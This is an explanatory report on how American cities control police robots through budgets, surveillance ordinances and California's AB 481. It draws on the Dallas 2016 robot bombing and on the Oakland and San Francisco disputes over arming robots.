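# Local democratic control of police and security robots, and what it suggests for AI oversight

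## Police robots and the ways a city can control them

Police robots are machines that officers or security guards send to look, listen, carry things or, very rarely, use force in places where a person would otherwise have to go. American police departments have owned them for decades, mostly for handling bombs, but they drew little public attention until July 2016, when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman. City councils, mayors and voters have argued ever since over whether police may own such robots, what the robots may do, and who decides.

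The debate over police robots is local because American policing is mostly local. A city or county runs the department, pays for most of it and writes many of its rules, so different places have tried different controls on similar equipment. Some of that equipment now moves and scans its surroundings partly on its own, which makes these local efforts somewhat relevant to the oversight of autonomous systems in general.

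### What the machines do and what people do

The oldest kind is the bomb-disposal robot, a tracked or wheeled platform with cameras and a jointed arm. A technician steers it while watching the video, and the software does little more than turn joystick movements into robot movements. San Francisco's fleet is typical. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) says that the department's robots date from between 2010 and 2017 and that specially trained officers control them, mainly around explosives and hazardous materials. Such robots stay in service for a long time, and some of Seattle's are nearly 20 years old, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Throwable robots are much smaller. An officer tosses one through a window or down a stairwell,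 then drives it from a handheld screen. Both kinds are remotely operated, meaning that a person directs their movements from a distance.

With four-legged robots, the officer gives general commands through a controller and the robot works out the rest. The best known is Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, whose first four-legged prototype had military research funding in 2005. Pusic and Garon (2024), in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, put Spot's commercial debut in 2019 and its price at roughly $75,000. Bloomberg gives a price of up to $250,000 and counts more than 60 SWAT and bomb squads in the United States and Canada that use it. In the sales webinar *Your partner in public safety*, Boston Dynamics staff explained that Spot uses five cameras to decide where to put each foot, keeps its own balance, and walks around obstacles when told to go forward. To open a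 door, the operator points to the handle on a screen, answers a few questions and lets go of the controls. Spot then turns the handle, wedges the door with a foot and walks through.

One incident from a sales webinar gives a fair picture of what people and software each do when police use a robot, even though such webinars show a product at its best. Massachusetts state police sent a Spot robot into a house in Hyannis after a barricaded man fired toward officers. The robot searched two floors and found the man in the basement, where he knocked it over. The operator used its self-righting function and followed the man up the stairs, and the man shot the robot three times. A person decided to enter, search and follow, while software handled climbing the stairs and getting up after the fall.

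Spot can also work with less supervision than that. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers described a feature for industrial sites that lets the robot open doors during preset "Autowalk" missions without a remote operator taking over. This is autonomous operation, in which the robot's own software moves it, runs its patrols or chooses its actions while a person supervises or is absent. Police and federal agencies nonetheless describe Spot by the way they use it. A federal immigration agency's purchase notice, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026), refers to a "remotely operated robotic capability". This describes the robot's use accurately but gives little information about what the same hardware could do under another setting. Boston Dynamics also releases major software updates a few times a year at no charge, including one that let Spot open new kinds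 of door, so the robot's abilities will grow after a council approves it, without another purchase order.

In daily use, wheeled security patrol robots come closest to operating autonomously. The owner sets an area or route, and the robot patrols it on its own, avoiding people and sending video to a remote guard. The guard can speak through the robot or stop it, but seldom steers it. Police, shopping centers, landlords and transit agencies all use these robots.

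Drones fall somewhere in between. A pilot can fly one by hand, but flight software normally keeps it steady, flies it to a chosen point and returns it to its starting place. In a "drone as first responder" program, a police drone takes off from a dock, often on a rooftop, and reaches the scene of an emergency call before officers do. A person usually decides where the drone goes and where its camera points, while the software does most of the flying.

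### Who holds which lever

A city's power over police robots depends first on its form of government. OpenStax's *County and City Government* explains that a strong mayor can veto the council's acts, hire and fire department heads and produce the budget. In a council-manager system, the council appoints a professional manager to run the administration, and the mayor has far less independent power. National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Mayoral Powers* cautions that "strong" and "weak" are the ends of a continuum. Dallas has a council-manager government, according to ILRC's *Understanding City Government Structures in Texas* (2020). So do nearly all cities in California, but most of the Californian cities with well-known robot disputes are exceptions. A 2016 Common Cause study, cited by Claremont McKenna College, listed only Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco, Fresno and Oakland as major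 Californian cities with strong mayors.

The table sets out the usual arrangement. City charters differ a good deal, above all on commissions, auditors and subpoenas.

| Lever | What it can do | Strong mayor | Strong council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Refuse money for a machine, or attach conditions | Mayor proposes, council adopts, mayor may veto | Manager usually drafts, council adopts |
| Contract approval | Stop a purchase, lease or service agreement | Council approves larger contracts, mayor's side signs | Council approves larger contracts, manager signs |
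| Surveillance ordinance | Force disclosure, or a vote, before police acquire or use a technology | Council passes it, but the mayor may veto | Council passes it |
| Civilian commission | Review proposals; in some cities, set police policy | Mayor often appoints some or all members | Council usually appoints members |
| Independent auditor | Examine records and publish findings | Often part of the executive branch | Often answers to the council |
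| Subpoena | Compel documents and testimony | Council, commission or auditor, where the charter allows | The same bodies, where the charter allows |
| Ballot measure | Bind mayor and council alike | Voters decide; the mayor may have a say in what reaches them | Voters decide; the council or petitioners propose |

The Minneapolis charter divides these powers between the mayor and the city council. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Roles of Mayor and City Council*, the mayor directs the police and proposes the budget, while the council adopts the budget, approves contracts and can override a veto with two thirds of its votes. The council can therefore refuse to pay for a drone program, but it can't give the police chief orders.

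The budget looks like the strongest control in the table, but police departments have several ways around it. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide from Restore the Fourth, a civil-liberties group that campaigns for such laws, lists surplus military equipment for the cost of shipping, federal security grants, loans from private police foundations, and gifts from wealthy donors. When a robot costs the city nothing, the council may have no spending item to vote on and may not even know that the robot exists.

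The commissions that review surveillance proposals vary by city. In Oakland, a privacy commission must review proposals before the council votes, while in Berkeley that job went to a police review commission, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that Oakland's commissioners are all volunteers from the community, whereas department heads hold 13 of the 15 seats on San Francisco's equivalent committee. Department heads may hesitate to refuse a colleague, but they are paid to read the proposals. EFF does not take a position on which model is better.

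An auditor's power is usually limited to publishing findings. A recent New York City Council law, for example, allows the city's commissioner of investigation to state in an audit that police wrongly withheld a product's name.

New York City's mayor can override even ballot measures proposed by the council or by citizens, and the state's governor left that power in place by vetoing a bill in late 2025, as LI Life Politics' *Blakeman* reported.

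### The model surveillance ordinance

Campaigners developed the surveillance ordinance to close the gap in city control that grants and gifts leave. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting it nationally in September 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. Officials in 11 cities announced bills at the launch, and the partners ranged from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, which works to limit federal power. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* set out eight principles. Two matter especially for robots: a council should approve specific technologies for specific, limited uses, and technology already in use should not be exempt.

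The current text, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires a city agency to get the council's approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, buys or borrows a surveillance technology, or puts an existing one to a new use. The agency must first write an impact report and a use policy, and both must be on the city's website for at least 21 days before a public hearing. The council may approve the proposal only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights, and that the technology will not burden some communities more than others. The agency must report each year on how it uses the technology, and the council must end or amend any approval that no longer meets the standard. Any person may sue over a violation, and a court must award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins.

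The model bill does not mention robots, but its definition of surveillance technology covers any vehicle that carries an electronic surveillance device. A camera-equipped bomb robot, a Spot, a patrol robot and a drone would all normally qualify, whether a person or a program steers them. Software updates are harder to classify because the bill counts a technology as new only if its capabilities differ in a "significant way" from those of an approved version, and in practice the police department will often be the first to judge what is significant.

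Cities have adopted the idea in two forms. A disclosure law requires police to publish what technology they have and how they will use it. The stronger form requires them to win a majority vote first, so a council can block a technology by doing nothing. New York City's POST Act of 2020 is the main example of disclosure alone, because the city charter gives the council no authority to deny the police a surveillance technology. Residents who object to a technology there have to challenge it another way. Laws that require a vote are much more common. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) compared the first 14 local measures and found that all required annual reports and all but New York's gave the council or another body the power to approve or reject acquisitions. The number of jurisdictions with local surveillance laws had reached 23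 by May 2024, and the ACLU of Georgia has since put it at 26.

Passing such a law does not guarantee that anyone uses it. Fidler found seven places with active oversight and four with none. Two other laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify one other. The inactive places tended to be small, and she acknowledges that their police may have bought little. She measured activity, such as a report filed or a policy reviewed, which does not show that police behaved differently. There is better evidence of an effect in Massachusetts. According to Restore the Fourth, police in Somerville withdrew requests for license-plate readers and video-analysis software after councilors pushed back, and the prospect of an ordinance in Cambridge ended a planned police partnership with Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. Restore the Fourth is an advocacy group and these are only two cases, but they suggest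 that much of the effect may come from requests that police withdraw or never make, which a count of votes would miss.

Enacted laws also tend to be weaker than the model law. Only eight of the 14 laws Fidler reviewed let residents sue in some form, and only three banned the nondisclosure agreements that vendors use to keep their products secret. EFF warns that councils can become "mere rubber stamps". New York University's Policing Project drafted a shorter alternative, the *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, reasoning that more cities would adopt a law with fewer requirements.

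### AB 481 step by step

Police robots worry people partly because of surveillance, but also because they can carry weapons. The ACLU extended its model to military equipment in its *CCOPSM Surveillance Military Equipment Model Bill* (2017), and California later put a similar procedure into state law. Assembly Bill 481, by Assemblymember David Chiu, passed the Assembly 48 to 25 and the Senate 24 to 11, according to LegiScan's *CA AB481* (2021). The law took effect on January 1, 2022. It applies to every city in the state, including charter cities, and lets them add stricter rules.

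California's Assembly Bill 481 applies to "military equipment". The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) says the equipment need not come from the military or resemble anything the military uses. The definition in the State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* has fifteen categories. The first is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which includes drones and bomb robots. Others include armored vehicles, explosive breaching tools, tear gas, sound cannons and "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind". A governing body, normally the city council or the county board of supervisors, can add other equipment that it thinks needs more oversight.

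Two phrases in the law leave room for dispute. A patrol robot that drives itself is arguably not "remotely piloted", so it could escape the category that covers less autonomous machines, unless it carries a weapon or the council adds it by name. The law also excludes "general equipment" that the federal Defense Logistics Agency, which handles military surplus, does not list as prohibited or controlled. The statute does not define general equipment, and the state's guidance repeats the exclusion without explaining how far it goes, so a department might argue that an ordinary commercial drone qualifies.

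The police department must write a public use policy that covers each type of equipment, with each manufacturer's model number counted as a separate type. For each type, the policy lists the quantity, capabilities, expected lifespan and cost, the purposes and authorized uses, the rules for each use, and the training officers need. It must also state who checks compliance, what sanctions apply, if any, and how residents can complain. Writing down authorized uses can reveal questions that nobody had settled. San Francisco's police had owned robots for more than a decade when they drafted their policy, and they said it was the first time the department had addressed the use of force by robot.

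**The hearing and vote.** The department posts the draft policy online at least 30 days before any public hearing. The governing body considers it in open session, hears public comment and, if it agrees, adopts the policy by ordinance. The department needs this approval before it seeks funds, applies for a grant, accepts a donation, buys, borrows or leases equipment, or uses existing equipment for a purpose or in a manner not yet approved. For equipment they already owned, departments had to start this process by May 1, 2022, and a department without approval 180 days after submitting its policy had to stop using the equipment. Because of that deadline, California councils spent 2022 debating robots that police had owned for years.

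**The standards.** Under Section 7071(d) the governing body may approve a policy only if it determines four things:

1. The equipment is necessary, because no reasonable alternative can achieve the same officer and civilian safety.
2. The policy will protect residents' rights and liberties as well as their safety and welfare.
3. Any equipment to be purchased is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives.
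4. Past use complied with the policy then in force, or the department has corrected the violations.

On paper, the necessity finding is stricter than the ACLU's cost-benefit test. But the statute does not require the council to give written reasons, and a council that wants to say yes can make all four findings in one sentence.

Within a year of approval, and every year after, the department reports how and why it used each type of equipment, any complaints, audits or violations, what the equipment cost, and what it plans to buy next. Within 30 days of publishing the report, it must hold a community meeting where anyone can ask questions.

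**Renewal.** The governing body then reviews its ordinance and votes on whether to renew it. If a type of equipment no longer meets the four standards, the body must either refuse to renew that authorization or require policy changes that fix the problem. A council can therefore withdraw authorization for one model of robot without affecting its other equipment. Approval under AB 481 is never legally permanent, although renewal can easily become routine.

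Enforcement is the weakest part of AB 481. Unlike the ACLU's model, it gives residents no express right to sue and sets no fine. State police agencies need only write and publish a policy, with no vote. The law's definition of a law enforcement agency doesn't cover federal agencies or private security companies, so a city's police may need a public vote to use a Spot robot that a warehouse owner could use without one.

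### Three tests

Three questions help in judging what these mechanisms achieved, from Dallas in 2016 to Minneapolis and St. Paul in 2026.

*Did the mechanism change what police could do?* This compares what officers were free to do before and after, whether by law or in practice. A narrower policy counts as a change, and so does a decision by police to withdraw a request. A hearing does not count if the plan goes ahead unchanged, however many people spoke.

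*Did the change last?* New councils and mayors take office, and a police department that loses a vote can ask again, citing a new grant or a new crime. A ban that lasts two years may still have been worthwhile, but it is a different achievement from a rule that survives an election.

*Would it have worked without a public outcry?* This is the hardest question to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. The best clue is the order of events. If a commission or council narrowed a proposal at its scheduled review, before any headlines, the procedure was probably responsible. If it approved the proposal and reversed itself after a week of protest, the procedure may only have alerted people to the proposal, and a robot that drew less attention might have kept its approval.

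## Dallas 2016 and Oakland 2022: arming a bomb-disposal robot

In July 2016, Dallas police became the first in the United States to kill a person with a robot, an ordinary bomb-disposal machine. Six years later, police in Oakland, California, wanted to keep the option of firing a shotgun from the same model of robot. Prosecutors and a grand jury examined the Dallas decision after the killing, while a civilian committee in Oakland considered the proposal before anyone had tried it.

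### The killing in Dallas

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police at a downtown Dallas protest against police brutality. Investigators said recent police shootings of Black men had upset him. He killed four Dallas officers and one regional transit officer before police cornered him in a building at El Centro College, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*.

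Negotiators then tried to talk to him. According to the Texas radio station KFYO, police chief David Brown said shortly after the killing that he had decided to use the robot because the negotiations had failed. His command staff agreed to the plan. Officers attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to the robot, sent it close to Johnson and set off the charge.

By Brown's account, the decision was the chief's. Neither the ACLU's model ordinance nor AB 481 existed yet, so no such law had required the department to explain in advance what its robot was for. The constitutional standard for all police force did apply. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an officer's force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), it held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe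 he threatens serious harm to them or to others. Both decisions are based on the danger a person poses and leave the choice of weapon largely open, which is why defenders of the Dallas police say that a bomb on a robot faces the same legal test as a rifle shot.

A grand jury declined to charge the officers on January 31, 2018, more than 18 months after the attack. Faith Johnson, the district attorney and no relation to the gunman, said a grand jury must examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime, but it does not judge whether a tactic was wise and cannot set rules for future standoffs.

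KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the decision appeared to end the investigation and that officials had withheld the ballistics reports and negotiation transcripts. Those records bear directly on the defense of the killing. Without them, nobody outside the investigation could check how the talks had gone or whom Johnson could still have shot.

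### Was the threat imminent?

In defense of the Dallas police, Johnson had killed five people and was still armed, and any officer who went in after him would have had to come within his range. Officers may use deadly force to protect other people as well as themselves, so the robot operator's safety does not by itself make the force unjustified. Courts judge a police sniper's shot by the danger to others, even when the sniper is safe on a distant roof.

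The Police Executive Research Forum, a membership group for police leaders, later made a general version of this argument. Its *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022) defended the city's plan to let police kill with robots as a last resort. It argued that departments should prepare for attacks in which a gunman has pinned everyone down, and that never thinking through their options would be a "failure of imagination".

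PERF also conceded that in most active-shooter attacks officers will have no time to send a robot and will have to risk their own lives. This limit matters more than PERF seems to allow. The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26*, the robot policy that came out of the dispute there, warns that operators need time to prepare a bomb-disposal robot and attach its tools. An armed robot is therefore most useful in a standoff, after police have contained the suspect. But that is also when the threat is hardest to call imminent, because officers who have time to build and deliver a bomb may also have time to keep talking or wait.

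Waiting is also dangerous, because a cornered gunman can still shoot at the officers around him. The objection doesn't defeat the defense, but it makes the defense depend on whether Johnson could have shot anyone at the moment of the explosion. The missing records might show whether he could.

Distance may also affect how readily officers use force. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, said in The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) that violence comes more easily "when it's just a button on a remote control". We can't tell from one killing whether he is right. An officer out of danger may instead be calmer and make fewer mistakes, and supporters of police robots often argue that distance gives officers time to avoid force altogether.

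The lack of specific rules is a more practical problem. Police train with rifles and have standing policies for them, but the Dallas officers were using a bomb-disposal robot to set off a bomb. A general policy on force covers when police may kill, but it would not normally specify how large a charge they may use or who must check the neighboring rooms first. An Oakland lieutenant, Joseph Turner, later said he was sure the Dallas officers had not expected to deliver a bomb by robot that day. He was arguing that police should be free to improvise, but his point is at least as good a reason to write the rules beforehand.

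### The shotgun question in Oakland

Oakland had a procedure for reviewing military equipment used by its police. The city council passed an ordinance on such equipment in July 2021, shortly before the state enacted AB 481. According to an internal police audit, *An Evaluation of the Oakland Police Department's Tracking Systems* (Johnson, Burgess-Medeiros and colleagues, 2023), the ordinance sends equipment policies to the civilian Police Commission, which makes a recommendation to the council. Unlike AB 481, the ordinance expressly lets people sue over violations. In May 2022 the commission set up a committee to review the department's equipment, and both residents and commissioners took part.

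At a video meeting on September 21, the committee discussed a robot attachment called a percussion-actuated nonelectric disruptor. It is essentially a shotgun barrel mounted on the robot, and it fires a blank shell or a jet of water to break up a suspected bomb. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz described how officers make sure that the shell is blank. When Jennifer Tu, a committee member from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, asked whether a live round would fit, he answered, "Yeah, physically a live round can go in."

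Jesse Hsieh, a police commissioner, asked whether the department planned to use one. Daza-Quiroz said no, then described cases in which it might, such as a gunman fortified inside a house. He said the department had never loaded a live round, for fear of breaking a $3,000 attachment. But when Tu proposed banning the practice, he replied, "I don't want to add a prohibited use," because police might need it later. He also cited Dallas, whose robot was the same model as Oakland's.

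The department favored wording that would have allowed lethal use in "certain catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". Tu objected that nobody had defined "high-risk" or "high-threat". When The Intercept asked for definitions, Daza-Quiroz answered that such incidents "can vary in scope and nature". Under that wording, the officers who wanted to use the robot would also have decided whether the situation qualified.

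The full commission met the next evening. According to the Oakland Police Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2022), Hsieh told his colleagues that the committee had learned within the past 24 hours that the robots could hold live ammunition. The commissioners voted 7–0 to recommend the robot policy with modifications and asked the committee to bring the changes back on October 13. A few minutes earlier, they had unanimously approved the drone policy without asking for changes. On October 13, the commission dealt with sound cannons and command vehicles and did not vote on the robots. By then, or within days, the committee and the department had agreed to ban all offensive use of robots against people except to deliver pepper spray.

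The Intercept published its account on October 17 and quoted Daza-Quiroz as saying that the department was still looking into lethal robots. The next afternoon, the Oakland Police Department announced in a short statement, *Message from OPD* (2022), that it would not add armed remote vehicles. After discussions with the chief and his executive team, the department "no longer wanted to explore that particular option".

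The order of events suggests that the procedure could work without an outcry, since the committee won the ban before the article appeared, in meetings that almost nobody was watching. Publicity may well explain why the department also gave up its longer-term ambition a day after the article. Tu suspected that police had agreed to the earlier compromise because more debate would have made them miss the deadline for submitting a policy, after which they might have lost the legal use of their robots altogether. If she was right, AB 481's deadline did as much to secure the ban as the committee's arguments, although someone still had to ask about the live round.

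### What the ban covers

The written policy forbids officers to load the disruptor with live ammunition or to use it as force against a person. A second officer must inspect the rounds to confirm they are blanks. The policy also bars any weapon or attachment it does not list, which would rule out a Dallas-style explosive. A commander may send a robot to an emergency outside the listed situations, but the ban on live rounds has no emergency exception.

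The policy is also narrower because a footnote limits it to robots that humans control directly and excludes "autonomous or partially autonomous" ones. A four-legged robot that places its own feet could fall outside it. The department would still need approval for one under the city ordinance or AB 481, but the commission and council would have to argue over weapons again.

According to the Oakland Police Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2023), the council sent back amendments to several equipment policies, and the commission voted 7–0 on January 26, 2023, to recommend the revised robot policy. The effective date is blank in the city's posted text.

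### Oakland's two commissions

The Police Commission has seven regular members and two alternates. Under the city charter, the mayor nominates three regular members and one alternate, subject to the council's approval. A selection panel appointed by the mayor and council proposes the others as a slate. In October 2026 the council declined the panel's latest slate after one nominee, a lawyer whose firm was involved in litigation with the city, raised doubts about his own eligibility. *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 10/24/2026 (2)* (Yassin, 2026) reported that the city attorney had advised the council to let the panel try again, and that a council leader looked forward to a possible change in the charter's rules on the commission.

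The commission has an advisory role on equipment. Hsieh opened the September 2022 debate by reminding members that they could only recommend that the council approve, modify or reject a policy. The Oakland Police Department's equipment policy names the council as the governing body but requires the department to go through the commission first. The commission has more power over the use of force, because changes to the department's policies on it need the commission's approval. The police auditors treat any use of military equipment as a use of force. A rule about shooting people from a robot concerns both equipment and force, which probably gave the committee more power than its advisory title suggests.

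Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission deals with surveillance technology. Its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor. Two were vacant that September. The commission reviews annual reports and can recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject a department's surveillance policy, but the council makes the decision.

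### When the council overruled the privacy commission

A dispute over license-plate cameras tested that arrangement in 2025. Oakland police already had access to 292 cameras owned by Flock Safety, which lets police search records of where cars have been. The police proposed a two-year, $2.25 million contract to keep those cameras and add 40 with live video. In October the privacy commission voted 4–2 against the plan because of the risk to privacy, Local News Matters reported. Two commissioners, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterward, complaining of a growing emphasis on mass surveillance.

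The plan then went to a council committee on November 18. More than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them opposed, and the committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Hofer, a former chair of the privacy commission, had sued the city the day before, alleging that police were not following their own rules for preventing out-of-state agencies from accessing the data. A police lieutenant told the committee that the department had blocked such access from the start.

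Four weeks after the tie, which had looked like a defeat for the police, the full council approved the plan 7–1 on December 16 (Local News Matters, 2025). Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes, and only Carroll Fife remained opposed. The privacy commission had examined the plan and given the council a clear warning, but the council was free to disregard it.

Even so, the city had not signed the contract by August 2026. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the Oakland Observer, Yassin's news site and a critic of the cameras, explained that a council vote only authorizes city staff to sign. The existing cameras were still running, probably under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but the new live-video cameras had not gone up. Nobody had publicly explained the delay. One guess is that Hofer's lawsuit caused it. If so, the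 lawsuit delayed an expansion that neither the commission's vote nor the committee's tie had stopped.

By the summer of 2026, the privacy commission and the police were no longer openly at odds. On June 4, commissioners voted 5–0 to endorse the department's 2025 report on its plate readers, finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). They also backed a policy change that would let police share plate data with two other city departments to investigate illegal dumping. This was not a straightforward reversal, because an annual report is a different question from a new contract. The commission's membership had also changed. Only six commissioners were on the roll by July, and the June meeting had exactly the five members it needed for a quorum. The July agenda included a report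 on allegations that two regional intelligence networks had gained unauthorized access to the plate data.

The Police Commission succeeded on robots and the privacy commission failed on cameras less because of formal powers than because of what each side stood to lose. The department had never tried an armed robot, and by holding out for one it could have lost the robots it used. The cameras were already in daily use, and business owners and some residents wanted more of them.

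Police interest in remote equipment has moved to drones. Oakland police deployed them 170 times in 2025, up from 145 the year before, Local News Matters (2026) reported from the department's annual equipment meeting. Daza-Quiroz, now an acting deputy chief, leads the drone program and wants to send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. The department reported no complaints about its military equipment in 2025. That may be an undercount, because the 2023 audit found that the internal-affairs software had no code for such complaints and recommended adding one. Daza-Quiroz also told residents that the department was considering donations because its budget was tight, though a donated drone would still need the council's approval.

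## San Francisco 2022: the vote to allow lethal robots and its reversal

On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill people in extreme cases. A week later it voted to forbid this. The 11-member board serves as both city council and county board, which made it the governing body under AB 481. The police department needed its approval to keep using equipment the department already owned, including 17 ground robots, five of which no longer worked. Oakland had settled the same question a few weeks earlier in meetings that few people watched, but San Francisco's decision became international news between the two votes.

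### How the deadly force option entered the draft

Mayor London Breed introduced the ordinance, which would approve an equipment policy written by the police department, on May 24. It went to the board's Rules Committee, whose members were Aaron Peskin (the chair), Rafael Mandelman and Connie Chan. Peskin told Mission Local (2022) that the first version of the policy was "actually silent on whether robots could deploy lethal force". The city had never approved or prohibited the use of force by robots, so this version would not have stopped the police from using them that way, and officers would have had only the department's general rules on force to follow. Jennifer Tu, who had asked about the live round in Oakland, was tracking AB 481 policies around the state and believed that most departments had not mentioned robots.

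Peskin tried to settle the matter by adding one sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later the police crossed it out in red and wrote instead that robots would "only be used as a deadly force option" when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". Read literally, this weighs the risk of death against other force options. The department presumably meant that no other option would work, but the sentence did not require officers to try other options first.

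Peskin accepted the new wording, saying the department had argued convincingly that lethal force might sometimes be "the only option". On November 14 the committee recommended the policy 3–0, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). By then the committee had considered the ordinance at six meetings. Members of the public had spoken at five of them, and several had objected.

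A dispute about rifles went much the same way. The department's first inventory left out all 608 of its semi-automatic assault rifles, 64 machine guns and 15 submachine guns, Mission Local reported. Police added them after Peskin objected. They then removed 375 of the rifles before the policy reached the full board, because the chief considered those standard-issue service weapons, which AB 481 exempts. Critics replied that the law, not the chief, defines military equipment. In both disputes, the police drafted the rules meant to restrain them, and the committee let their version go forward.

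### The first vote

KQED reported that the full board debated the policy for more than two hours on November 29. Hillary Ronen, who opposed lethal robots, moved an amendment, but the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day do not include its text. The amendment failed by one vote after Peskin, who had seconded it, withdrew his support and voted against it.

Peskin then offered his own two-part amendment. The first part replaced the phrase about outweighing other options. Police could now use a robot to kill if they had tried "alternative force options or de-escalation tactics" without success, or if they had evaluated those alternatives and concluded that none would work. The second part limited authorization to the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. Even the policy's opponents voted for that limit. The board approved the amended policy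 8–3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and the board's president, Shamann Walton, against.

The amendments made the rule clearer without making it much stricter. Officers could still skip every alternative as long as they had considered them. The limit on who could give the order would have prevented a hasty decision by a sergeant at the scene, but not the Dallas killing at the center of the debate, because the chief there had made the decision himself.

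### The week between the votes

The policy was not yet law. The City and County of San Francisco's *Charter Amendment Modernizing City Contracting* (2026), a proposal on another subject, reproduces the charter's rule that the board must pass each ordinance at two separate meetings at least five days apart, and must hold a further reading if it amends the text at the second. A resolution needs only one reading. AB 481 requires a governing body to adopt equipment policies by ordinance, so the state law caused a week's delay in San Francisco, whether or not its drafters foresaw this.

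The second reading is usually a formality. A writer for SFist (2022) who watches the board's meetings almost every week couldn't recall a reversal since December 2020, when the supervisors changed their minds about banning smoking in apartments.

The first vote drew attention far outside the city. IoT World Today's *San Francisco Reverses Killer Robot Ruling* reported that 44 community organizations signed an open letter to the board. On December 5, the three supervisors who had voted no joined a protest outside City Hall. TribLive reported dozens of protesters, while *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, a press release welcoming the ban, reported more than 100.

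At the rally, Preston also raised a legal objection, saying the department had posted the proposed policy on its website on a Friday, three days before a Monday hearing, according to the SF Independent Journal. AB 481 requires 30 days' notice. Whether the department broke the law depends partly on whether a revised draft counts as a new proposal, which the statute does not specify. Restarting the 30 days after every revision would make a council wait a month to correct a sentence, but never restarting them would let police post a harmless draft and add the contentious part later. The deadly force sentence was added in much this way, though it seems to have been a response to Peskin's ban and not planned from the start.

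The ordinance that the board eventually passed has its own 30-day posting rule, but that rule applies to the police department's public hearing on the policy, not to hearings before the supervisors, so it would not clearly prevent a repeat.

The objection may have mattered more politically than legally. A supervisor who wanted to change their vote could say the public had not had enough time, which is easier than admitting the first vote was a mistake.

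### The second vote

News reports gave different counts for the December 6 vote to ban lethal robots. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) called it unanimous, while *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All*, a Bay City News report by Wynkoop, put it at 8–3. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) contain both results because the supervisors voted several times that day on File No. 220641, the police equipment ordinance. They voted 8–3 to add the ban and 11–0 for the whole policy, including the ban.

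| Date | Motion | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 29 | Ronen's amendment | Failed 5–6 | Dorsey, Mandelman, Peskin, Safai, Stefani, Walton |
| Nov. 29 | Peskin's wording on alternatives to deadly force | Passed 9–2 | Ronen, Walton |
| Nov. 29 | Only three named officials may authorize it | Passed 11–0 | |
| Nov. 29 | Policy, first reading | Passed 8–3 | Preston, Ronen, Walton |
| Dec. 6 | Delete the November 29 wording and add nothing | Passed 6–5, then rescinded 11–0 | Dorsey, Mandelman, Ronen, Stefani, Walton |
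| Dec. 6 | Delete that wording and add the ban | Passed 8–3 | Dorsey, Mandelman, Stefani |
| Dec. 6 | Policy with the ban | Passed 11–0 | |
| Dec. 6 | Send a copy of the file, limited to robots, to the Rules Committee | Passed 11–0 | |
| Dec. 13 | Policy with the ban, final passage | Passed 10–1 | Dorsey |

Ronen and Walton both opposed lethal robots, but they voted against Peskin's first motion to delete the wording that allowed them. The likely explanation is in San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), which approves the police department's policy "with the following modification". Peskin's motion removed the modification without replacing it, which would apparently have restored the department's original sentence about outweighing other options. Ronen then moved to rescind the vote, the board agreed unanimously, and Peskin tried again with a new sentence added: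 "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The board seems to have needed help from a deputy city attorney, who answered questions throughout.

The three supervisors who had voted against the ban then voted for the policy containing it, probably because the department needed approval for the rest of its equipment, including its armored truck and flashbang grenades. If AB 481's 180-day limit on using unapproved equipment began when Breed introduced the ordinance, it had run out on November 20. In that case, sending the whole policy back to committee would have left the police without authority to use that equipment, which may be why the board passed the policy with the ban and sent only the robot question back.

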